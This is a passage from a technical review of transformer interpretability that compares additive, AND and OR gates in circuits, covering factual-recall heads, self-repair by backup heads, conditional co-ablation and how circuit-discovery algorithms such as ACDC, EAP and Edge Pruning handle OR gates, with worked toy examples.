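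An additive mechanism can produce a decision that behaves like an AND. Chughtai and colleagues describe a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit of "true" for multiples of 2, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and "false" has a constant advantage of 1.5. The logits are additive, but the answer is "true" only when both circuits contribute.

The paper's definition of "additive" also differs from that of an additive gate. It requires several components that independently raise the right answer's score, that favour different sets of tokens, and whose sum does better than any of them alone. Two identical heads with no interaction would form an additive gate but wouldn't meet the paper's definition, because they favour the same tokens.

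To test whether each mechanism matters, Chughtai and colleagues ablated its direct path to the logits, so that backup components could not compensate. For the sports prompts, the loss was 0.68 before ablation. It rose by 17% without the subject heads, 254% without the relation heads, 346% without the mixed heads and 483% without the MLPs. On questions about macronutrients, removing the relation heads raised the loss by only 11%, so the average shares hide large differences between relations. Because the researchers removed one mechanism at a time, these experiments do not measure interactions between mechanisms.

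Chughtai and colleagues found more direct evidence that the relation heads work independently of the subject. They swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts with different subjects. On average, this did not reduce performance for sports, and it reduced the logit difference only slightly for countries.

In the larger Pythia-6.9b, the separation was weaker. Relation head 26.6 attended only to the relation, but it favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham because information about the player had already moved to the relation tokens. Blocking attention from those tokens to the subject made the head produce much the same list of sports for every player. The head's contribution in the intact model therefore depends on earlier heads, even though it still enters the logits as a separate term.

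Relation-only answers also appear early in training in much smaller models. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) describes models that first learn to give any answer that fits the relation and only later use the subject.

### Factual recall in newer models

Later studies still cite the additive account, but those described here mostly test other parts of the process. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) split head outputs by source token in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers to identify which of five relations a text expressed. The classifiers were about 90% accurate when given the heads' whole contributions, but about 65% accurate when given only what the heads took from the subject's last token. This fits the idea that much of the relation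 information comes from elsewhere in the prompt, but a classifier's success doesn't show that the model adds the contributions independently.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied the earlier stage, in which the model builds up facts at the subject's tokens. For each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for a minimal sequence of layers that could process the name and give the right answer while the skipped layers received activations for another person. The sequences averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding, and about 80% of prompts in each model had an alternative sequence.

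An additive readout can therefore depend on a serial process before it. However, Hochman and colleagues count a sequence as successful if the model's top answer stays correct, so part of the apparent serial dependence could come from layers that each add part of the total needed to reach a threshold.

The components involved also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the subject's last token, so the shares measured in Pythia are a poor guide to those in other models. None of these three studies ablates subject and relation contributions together at the readout, which would directly test the 2024 result.

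### What undermines an additive reading

Normalisation makes the effect of each contribution depend on the others, because σ depends on the whole stream. Suppose two components each write 3 in the direction of the answer, and the rest of the stream has length 4 at right angles to it. Dividing by the stream's length gives an answer signal of 0.83 with both components, 0.60 with one and 0 with neither. The ratio r is −0.44, partway to an OR gate, although neither component responds to the other. If the rest of the stream has length 40, r is only −0.01, so the effect matters mainly when the ablated components make up a large part of the stream. Holding σ at its clean value in all four runs removes this source of interaction at the output.

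The scale also has to be the same for every component. Chughtai and colleagues give a formula in their appendix that applies LayerNorm to each head's output separately. Taken literally, this would enlarge weak contributions and shrink strong ones, and the contributions would no longer add up to the logit. Elsewhere they treat LayerNorm as a single scaling factor, which avoids the problem.

Percentages are hard to interpret when components cancel each other. If three components contribute 6, 4 and −5, the total is 5 and their shares are 120%, 80% and −100%. Leaving out the negative component changes the first two shares to 60% and 40%. Chughtai and colleagues left out several suppressive components when they calculated the shares in the table, so those figures don't describe the whole logit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out a related weakness in path patching, which treats a set of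 paths as unimportant if their effects roughly cancel on the prompts tested, even though they may not cancel on others.

A later component that responds to an earlier one can change the ablation pattern without changing how their outputs add up. Suppose A writes 1 towards the right answer, and B writes 1 plus k times A's output. Ablating either component sets its output to zero.

| k | Shares of A and B | Damage from ablating A, B, both | r |
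|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | +0.33 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −0.33 |
| −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | −1 |

In every row, the logit is the sum of the two outputs, and each share equals the damage from ablating that component's direct path. But ordinary ablation can make the pair look like anything from a partial AND to a perfect OR, because B's output changes when A is ablated. In the last row, B has a share of zero and ablating it alone does nothing, yet it fully replaces A when A is ablated.

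## Finding OR gates when a backup is dormant

Tests that ablate one component at a time can miss an OR gate when one of its components is a dormant backup. Ablating the main component activates the backup, which makes up for most of the loss, so the damage is small. Ablating the backup alone also does little damage, because it was contributing little. Both components therefore look unimportant. The four-run test would reveal the gate, but a researcher would have no reason to run it on that pair without already suspecting them.

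Ablating a group of heads can reveal only a small part of their contribution. In the IOI experiments of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the three name movers in GPT-2 small directly add 2.52 to the logit difference in favor of the right name, but ablating all three lowers the model's logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29.

### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in 2022 by knocking out the name movers and seeing which other heads then wrote more towards the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the experiment with zero ablation and adds up the direct contributions of all 144 heads.

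| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | After ablating the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.567 | +1.680 | +1.113 |
| 133 other heads | −0.773 | +0.392 | +1.165 |

The backups replace 44% of what the name movers wrote, and the other 133 heads replace 46%. The paper credits the backups with the compensation, but by this count they supply slightly less than half of it. The combined effect of the other heads was against the right name before the ablation and towards it afterwards. Part of this change probably comes from the negative name movers, whose effect Wang and colleagues had found to be weaker after the name movers were ablated.

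McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a much larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They measured how much each layer directly contributed to the model's top answer before and after the ablation. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

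Late MLP layers also responded to the ablation, by lowering the top answer's score less than they did in the intact model. The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their relative sizes changed with depth. At layer 23 of 32, where the combined response tracked the loss most closely, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that had stopped lowering the answer's score.

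Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues say they disprove this, because their model never trained with dropout. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but leaves open whether dropout contributed in GPT-2. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks components and so favors networks that still work when this happens.

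Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the effect also occurs on ordinary text when a researcher ablates a single head. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families, including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens of its training data.

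The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the loss, so that ablating a useful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms:

- Ablation usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation enlarges what remains. This restored about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.
- A few neurons in later MLP layers had been cancelling part of the head's output, and they cancelled less once it was gone. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of the ablated head's contribution in over 40% of cases.

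The 30% figure is only a rough guide. Rushing and Nanda calculated it as a share of the head's contribution, with negative values set to zero, but elsewhere describe it as a share of the self-repair. If 70% of a head's loss is repaired, 30% of its contribution is 43% of the repair. The neurons involved also changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The study covers only direct contributions to the output, so we can't infer from it how far models repair the loss of a head that works through other heads.

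### When the repair is partial

Suppose component A writes X towards the answer, and ablating it lowers the output by only 0.3X. Later components have restored 70% of the loss, either because a backup started writing 0.7X or because an eraser that had been writing −0.7X stopped. Rushing and Nanda use the eraser case, with these proportions, as an example. The table compares the two cases when one component does all the repair.

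| | A and a backup | A and an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both intact | X | 0.3X |
| Output with A ablated | 0.7X | 0 |
| Output with the other component ablated | X | X |
| Output with both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from ablating A | 0.3X | 0.3X |
| Damage from ablating the other component | 0 | −0.7X |
| Damage from ablating both | X | 0.3X |
| Interaction I | −0.7X | −0.7X |
| Ratio r | −0.7 | −2.3 |

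Ablating only A does the same damage, and gives the same calculated self-repair of 0.7X, whether the other component is a backup or an eraser. The interaction is also the same. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by ablating the other component, both alone and together with A. If it is a backup, ablating both components does more than three times the damage of ablating A alone. If it is an eraser, ablating both does no more damage than ablating A alone, and ablating the eraser alone improves the output.

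Only the backup forms an OR gate with A, and the gate is partial. For a fully dormant backup, r equals minus the share of the loss that the backup restores. An eraser responds to A's output by counteracting it, but can't produce the answer in A's place. A study that counts every component whose contribution rises after an ablation puts backups and erasers in the same group.

### Two active inputs, or "A, otherwise B"

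Both senders of an OR gate may be active, or one may be active while the other is dormant. Philosophers call the first case overdetermination and the second pre-emption. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) illustrates pre-emption with a general, a major and a private. The private acts on the general's order, but if the general had stayed silent, the major's order would have made him act anyway. Asking what would have happened without the general therefore fails to identify the general as the cause.

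*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies these ideas to neural networks. It argues that redundancy is common, since researchers can remove many of a trained network's parts with little loss of performance. It concludes that any method based on single interventions will miss causes. It treats backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of pre-emption.

In activation patching, denoising either sender can restore the behaviour if both were working in the clean run. But a pre-empted backup was dormant in that run, so its saved output contains almost nothing to restore.

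| Experiment | Both senders active | A, otherwise B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | no effect | no effect |
| Noise B | no effect | no effect |
| Denoise A | restores the behaviour | restores the behaviour |
| Denoise B | restores the behaviour | no effect |
| Ablate A and B | breaks the behaviour | breaks the behaviour |
| Ablate A, hold B at its clean output | no effect | breaks the behaviour |

The rule that denoising finds every input of an OR gate holds only if both inputs are active. Denoising and noising both miss a dormant backup. Ablating A and its backup B together detects the backup whether it is active or dormant, but can't show which. Ablating A while holding B at its clean output distinguishes the two cases, because B can't respond to the loss of A.

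Before the ablation, the eight backup name movers already write about a third of what they write afterwards (0.567 out of 1.680). Two of them, heads 9.0 and 9.7, can't change their output in response to the loss of any name mover, because they are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and in an earlier layer than the third name mover, 10.0.

"Backup" also describes a head's role on certain prompts better than a kind of head. Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers moving names on ordinary text, and the backups also began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that both sets of heads respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and the name movers, which come earlier, remove that signal when they act. Rushing and Nanda connect this with the iterative inference hypothesis, the idea that each layer improves on the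 current guess at the answer. They also list evidence against it, including their informal observation that models do not seem to compensate for the loss of previous token heads or induction heads.

### Conditional co-ablation

Once a researcher has found the main components, they can look for backups by removing those components and testing everything else again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this idea into a scoring method. The steps for the IOI name movers are:

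1. Choose the primary set S, here the three name movers, and run the intact model to record its logits at the last token.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate all of S together and record the logits as a new baseline.
4. Ablate each of the 141 heads again with S still ablated, and record the change from the new baseline.
5. Convert each change into a size, subtract the size found in step 2 from the size found in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

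The size of a logit change v is

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over prompts,

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives token i and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. The formula ignores any change that raises all the logits equally, and it gives most weight to tokens that the model considers likely. It doesn't require the researcher to name a right answer.

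The procedure is the four-run test with the whole primary set S in place of A1 and each candidate head in turn as A2. The change in a candidate's effect includes its interactions with every combination of heads in S, so the researcher doesn't have to test those combinations separately. After the intact run, the method takes 283 runs of the model over the prompts. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and would miss interactions among three or more heads.

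Subtracting the intact effect also separates backups from erasers. In the example with 70% repair, ablating the backup changes the output by 0 before A's removal and by 0.7X after it, so the backup's score is positive. The eraser's effect shrinks from 0.7X to 0, so its score is negative. A head that switches from opposing the answer to supporting it is harder to classify, because E measures only the size of an effect. Backup head 11.2 switched this way when Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ablated the name movers, but its effect on the logit difference became smaller. A ranking by growth in size could therefore place this head below one that does nothing.

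*Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that no score based on a single component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can always identify a backup. The proof uses an output of q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the primary set is intact and b is the backup's activation, which is also 1. While q is 1, changing b has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero, exactly as for an irrelevant component. The formula expands to q + b − qb, which is symmetric in q and b. It therefore describes an OR gate with two active inputs as well as a backup that matters only when the primary set fails, and denoising b would reveal its effect.

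### Results on the name movers

The joint ablations confirm that the backups can substitute for the name movers, but only partly.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads does almost twice the damage that the single ablations predict. Treating the name movers and the backups as two groups gives r = (0.28 + 0.30)/1.30 − 1 = −0.55, a little over halfway from additive to OR. With all eleven heads ablated, the model still keeps about half of its original logit difference of 2.57, so other components also contribute to the answer.

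*Conditional Co-Ablation* scores the ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in the effect, wrong primary set | about 0.40 |

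The wrong sets were the 16 groups, out of 5,000 random groups of three heads, that best matched the name movers in layer depth, in how much damage ablating them did and in how far it shifted the output. Since these sets did no better than chance, the method seems to respond to which heads are missing, not just to how badly the ablation disrupts the model. Holding the normalisation at its clean values raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't create the result.

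With only 8 backups among the 141 candidates, an AUC of 0.941 still leaves many other heads near the top of the ranking. The top eight places contain four backups, and the top twenty contain about six. Some simpler scores have similar AUCs. Ranking heads by how strongly their activity correlates with that of the name movers in the intact model gives 0.93, and ranking them by how much attention they pay to the right name gives 0.96. The proof doesn't rule out these scores, since they compare heads with one another or use knowledge of the task. But the attention score works only because researchers already know what name movers do.

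The labels could also inflate the method's score, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same name movers. The researchers therefore made a second list, without removing anything, of heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little. This list had five heads, three of which were among the original eight, and the method scored 0.983 on it.

The researchers then tested whether the backups' response matters. They ablated the name movers while holding the documented backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the method's top eight heads fixed in the same way lowered it by 0.90, so heads outside the documented list probably take part in the repair.

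Evidence from other settings is weaker. Over twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In each of eight other models, ablating four induction heads and then ten more that the method selected did more damage than ablating the same four and ten random heads. However, ablating ten heads selected by the best attribution score from the intact model did about as much damage on average as ablating the method's ten.

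The method also requires the researcher to supply the primary set. A partial set can be enough, since one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers reduced the AUC to 0.74. Ranking heads by single ablation is a poor way to choose the set, because self-repair hides the importance of the main components too. Direct contributions and denoising are better guides, as the results for name mover 9.9 showed.

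### The counterweight account

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether ablation activates dormant backups. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the main component in the intact model, mostly by opposing it. In their account, ablation weakens the signal these components oppose, so their opposition shrinks and the output recovers.

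To test this, they vary the strength of the signal instead of deleting it. Their main task asks four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether a statement is true. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in one fact. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, account for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They set a core neuron's activation to

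a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

where m is the midpoint between its values on the two statements, Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original, and λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

At each dose, they measure how much a later unit contributes to the verdict by swapping in the value that the unit takes on the partner statement. A component that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found approximately straight lines:

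E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. A unit with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. Of the 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

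Some of these counterweights clearly oppose the answer in the intact model. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowers the verdict margin by 2.1 there, but ends up raising it by 3.9 as the researchers push the core away from its clean value. The model's weights partly predict which units will respond. Units whose input weights align better with what the core writes tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

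Ahmad and colleagues then tested the idea on IOI. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names to make each partner prompt. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. Negative name mover 10.7, which earlier work had shown to suppress whatever token the model is currently predicting, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The other six slopes add up to only −0.36. Two of the heads they list as backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response.

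The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays doesn't indicate how common each is in these models, because the researchers chose units whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth. The IOI test covers ten heads in one small model. The held-out doses lie between fitted ones, so they show a smooth response but can't rule out a gentle curve. The responses level off beyond −1.

Their claim that every ablation is a dose also applies most directly to neurons, because a neuron's activation is a single number. A head writes a vector, and the vector that replaces it may not lie on the line between the head's outputs on two prompts. Even when it does, the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Replacing head 9.6's output with its mean gave a typical dose near 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs.

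### What would decide between the accounts

Both a backup and an eraser can produce a straight line with a negative slope. In the example with 70% repair, suppose X is 1 and each component responds in proportion to the dose.

| Component | Contribution at dose 1 | Contribution at dose 0 | own | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Eraser | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |

Both count as counterweights by their slopes, but their contributions differ at dose 1, in the intact model. The seven negative slopes on IOI therefore don't establish that the backup name movers oppose the correct name.

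*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports measurements that support part of each account. It weakened the three name movers in steps of 25% and ablated one backup at a time. The average damage rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, which is almost exactly a straight line. This agrees with Ahmad and colleagues that the backups respond before the name movers fail completely. But the damage is already positive when the name movers are intact, so on average these heads support the answer rather than oppose it. They are better described as heads that help a little and help more as the name movers weaken than as "dormant backups" or "released opposition". Averages over eight heads could still hide individual heads that switch on suddenly or oppose the answer.

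Release of opposition is a more convincing explanation for head 10.7, and perhaps for much of the change in the 133 heads outside the documented circuit branch. When the researchers ranked heads by how much their direct contribution rose after the ablation, 10.7 repeatedly appeared in the top eight alongside true backups. Neither this ranking nor holding components at their intact outputs distinguishes backups from erasers. In the example, preventing the response removes 0.7X whether the response is a backup starting or an eraser stopping.

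The two papers disagree about head 10.6. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a typical dormant backup whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21, while Ahmad and colleagues find a slope within two standard errors of zero. The third name mover, 10.0, can't explain the difference because it is in the same layer as 10.6. Zero ablation may disturb the model more than a dose between 1 and −1 does, or later heads may cancel the extra contribution before it reaches the output.

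Repeating the four-run test at several doses, from dose 1 (name movers intact) to dose 0 (name movers fully ablated), would answer most of these questions. At each dose, the output is measured with and without each later head. A head is a backup if ablating it does no damage at dose 1 and increasing damage as the dose falls. The shape of that increase shows whether the head switches on or responds in proportion to the weakening of the name movers. A head is an eraser if ablating it improves the output at dose 1 and makes no difference at dose 0. In that case, its negative interaction with the name movers is not evidence of an OR gate.

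## What circuit-discovery algorithms keep and miss at each gate

Circuit-discovery algorithms start from a model's whole graph and return a subgraph, so researchers don't need to pick out candidate components in advance. Chen and colleagues divide these algorithms into three families: greedy search, gradient estimates and learned masks. Most of them work by noising, which finds AND and additive gates in full but at most part of an OR gate.

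The examples below apply each family of algorithms by hand to the earlier toy units, which are ReLU(x − 1) for AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR and ReLU(x) for additive. Each unit has two senders, and each sender adds 1 to x when it is clean.

### Greedy search

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with every edge clean and works backwards from the output. At each receiver, it corrupts the incoming edges one at a time. If corrupting an edge raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, ACDC restores the edge and keeps it in the circuit.

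At the OR unit, corrupting the edge from A1 lowers x from 2 to 1 and leaves the output at 1, so ACDC removes the edge. Corrupting the edge from A2 then lowers both x and the output to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge. If ACDC had started with A2, it would have kept the edge from A1 instead. ACDC keeps only the last edge it examines at an OR gate, however many senders the gate has.

At the AND unit, corrupting either edge lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps both. It also keeps both additive edges, as long as corrupting either one lowers the output by more than τ.

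The denoising version starts with every edge corrupted and leaves an edge clean if cleaning it changes little. At the AND unit, cleaning A1 does nothing, so A1 drops out of the circuit. Cleaning A2 then turns the unit on, so A2 stays. Both OR edges stay because either one turns the unit on by itself.

By default, ACDC examines senders from the latest layer to the earliest, and from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. It therefore keeps only the earliest sender of an OR gate, which would usually be the main component rather than a later backup. The order can also change the size of the circuit. For the receiver (A1 AND A2) OR A3, examining A3 first keeps A1 and A2, while any other order keeps only A3. On an induction task in a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better results by examining the heads within each layer from the lowest-numbered to the highest.

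### Gradient estimates

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid patching each edge separately. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of corrupting an edge from the slope of the output measure L in the clean run:

score = |(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean|

Here e_clean and e_corr are the edge's clean and corrupted activations. Two forward passes and one backward pass give every edge's score, and the researcher keeps the k edges with the highest scores. For denoising, Chen and colleagues take the slope in the corrupted run instead. In the toy units, each activation changes by 1, so an edge's score equals the slope.

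| Unit | Slope at x = 2 | Found by noising | Slope at x = 0 | Found by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | both edges | 0 | neither |
| OR | 0 | neither | 1 | both edges |
| Additive | 1 | both edges | 1 | both edges |

(The additive unit bends exactly at x = 0, so the table gives the slope just above that point.)

These estimates are exact, because corrupting one OR edge alone has no effect. EAP misses the gate because it scores each edge with all the others intact. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Greedy search finds one OR edge because it leaves earlier edges corrupted when it tests the next.

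The straight-line approximation adds its own errors. Suppose A1 outputs 1.5 and A2 outputs 0.5, so x is still 2 in the clean run. Corrupting A1 lowers the OR unit's output by 0.5, but A1's score there is 0. Corrupting A1 lowers the AND unit's output by 1, but A1's score there is 1.5.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with measured effects in a four-layer model completing Python documentation. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and they estimate that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. Even so, EAP recovered circuits from earlier research better than ACDC on average over three tasks. EAP fails at every gate if the output measure is the KL divergence from the clean run, because that divergence is at its minimum in the clean run and all its slopes there are zero.

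EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients) averages the slope over a path between the clean and corrupted values. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as a remedy when the measure is flat around the clean point. Whether it helps at an OR gate depends on the path. If only A1 changes, x goes from 2 to 1 and the slope is zero throughout. If both senders change together, x goes from 2 to 0 and the average slope is ½, so each OR edge scores 0.5.

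AND and OR edges both score 0.5 along the same path, so EAP-IG can find both gates but can't distinguish them. A common variant changes the model's inputs gradually, which changes all the senders at once, though not necessarily at the same rate.

Giving every important edge a score above zero doesn't guarantee a working circuit. Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of equal size in their copying experiments. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. The researchers point out that ranking edges independently can select edges that don't connect to one another.

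### Learned masks

Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al.) gives every edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The receiver gets z times the clean activation plus (1 − z) times the corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to bring the circuit's output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the masks towards zero. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

The effect of the penalty is easier to see with a simplified loss, equal to the part of the gate's effect that the circuit fails to reproduce plus λ for each edge the circuit keeps. The table assumes that the gate's full effect is 1 and that each input to an additive gate contributes 0.5.

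| Edges kept | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2λ | 2λ | 2λ |
| one | 1 + λ | λ | 0.5 + λ |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With λ = 0.1, the lowest-loss circuit keeps both AND edges, both additive edges and one OR edge. With λ between 0.5 and 1, it drops the AND and additive edges but still keeps one OR edge, because that edge alone provides the OR gate's full effect and adds only one penalty.

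The starting masks can decide which OR edge survives. The masks are random during training. If the circuit contains A1's edge with probability p1 and A2's with probability p2, independently, the expected lost effect is (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Raising p1 reduces it at a rate of 1 − p2. The less likely the circuit is to contain A2's edge, the more strongly training raises p1, so a small initial lead tends to grow.

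At an AND gate, the expected loss is 1 − p1p2, so raising p1 reduces it at a rate of p2. The two probabilities therefore tend to rise or fall together. If both fall below λ, the penalty outweighs the benefit of either edge and the algorithm can drop both, even when keeping both would give a lower loss.

### The families compared

| Family | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
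|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (ACDC) | both | one | one | both |
| Gradient estimates (EAP) | both | neither | neither | both |
| Learned masks (Edge Pruning) | both | one | one | both |

All three families find both additive edges in either direction if each share is large enough. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern from running the algorithms on their toy transformer. In Conmy and colleagues' earlier OR-gate test, ACDC kept one input, a gradient-based method kept neither, and a mask-based method kept one input and several unnecessary nodes.

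Running two algorithms in sequence doesn't necessarily help. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most edges, then ACDC on the rest. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) follows EAP with Edge Pruning, and sets the cut-off low enough to keep components with weak scores that may work together with others. But at a perfect OR gate both edges score zero, so any cut-off above zero removes them before the second algorithm starts.

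In GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits were much less faithful than those found by ACDC or Edge Pruning. Bhaskar and colleagues compared IOI circuits that left out 96.6% of the model's edges. With 200 prompts, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. EAP's divergence was still 3.78 with 100,000 prompts, so a small sample doesn't explain the gap. The gap could come from EAP missing OR gates or from errors in its straight-line approximation.

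### The smallest faithful and complete circuits

Chen and colleagues also derive the smallest circuits that do as well as possible on faithfulness and on completeness, measuring completeness with the removal test.

- The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains all AND edges, all additive edges and one edge from each OR gate.
- The smallest circuit with the best completeness contains all OR edges, all additive edges and one edge from each AND gate.

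The proof covers each gate separately. A faithful circuit needs every AND edge, because leaving one out turns the receiver off. It also needs every additive edge, because leaving one out loses that edge's contribution. It needs only one edge into each OR gate, because one keeps the receiver fully on and a second only makes the circuit larger.

The removal test corrupts the circuit's edges. Corrupting one edge into an AND receiver is enough to turn it off. Corrupting an additive edge removes only that edge's contribution, so the circuit has to contain all the additive edges. An OR receiver stays on until every edge into it is corrupted.

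This explains why noising favours faithfulness and denoising favours completeness. The denoising algorithms search for a small set of edges that must stay corrupted to keep the behaviour absent when everything else is clean, which at a single gate is the removal test.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the result with a circuit in which B1 = A1 AND A2, B2 = A3 OR A4, and the output is C = B1 + B2. Suppose B1 and B2 each contribute 1 when on, so the full output is 2. Every circuit in the table also contains the edges B1 → C and B2 → C.

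| Senders in the circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output after removing only the sender edges | Output after removing all the circuit's edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two smallest faithful circuits are {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A4}. The circuit {A1, A3, A4} passes the removal test but gives only half the output on its own, because B1 lacks A2.

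The proof holds for gates whose receivers connect directly to the output, but the last column shows that it does not extend to edges in a circuit with several layers. Removing B1 → C and B2 → C is enough to bring the output to zero, so the smallest complete circuit has two edges and none of the four senders. In a circuit with several layers, the removal test detects a missing OR sender only if the receiver's own path to the output stays intact.

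The subset test of Wang and colleagues, which removes the same edges from the circuit and the model, doesn't have this problem. If the circuit omits A4, removing A3 lowers the circuit's output to 1 while the model's stays at 2.

In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván point out that the subset test includes faithfulness as a special case, because the removed subset can be empty. Under that test, the smallest complete circuit contains all edges of all three gates. From a toy model with a backup head, they also conclude that a complete circuit has to include every backup. They call this a debatable design decision.

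### Disabling or preserving a behaviour

Cutting either of B1's sender edges disables it, but disabling B2 requires cutting both of its sender edges. Preserving the behaviour requires protecting A1, A2 and at least one of A3 and A4. A circuit found by noising is therefore a better guide to what to protect than to what to cut, because cutting the edges from A1, A2 and A3 leaves B2 on through A4.

Cutting B1 → C and B2 → C would also disable the behaviour, but edges close to the output may serve other behaviours too.

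Chen and colleagues suggest using gate labels when one task uses an edge that another task requires removing. A researcher can safely remove the edge if it belongs to an OR gate in the first task and another sender to that gate remains. They leave testing this idea to future work.

### Do OR gates explain why circuits vary between runs?

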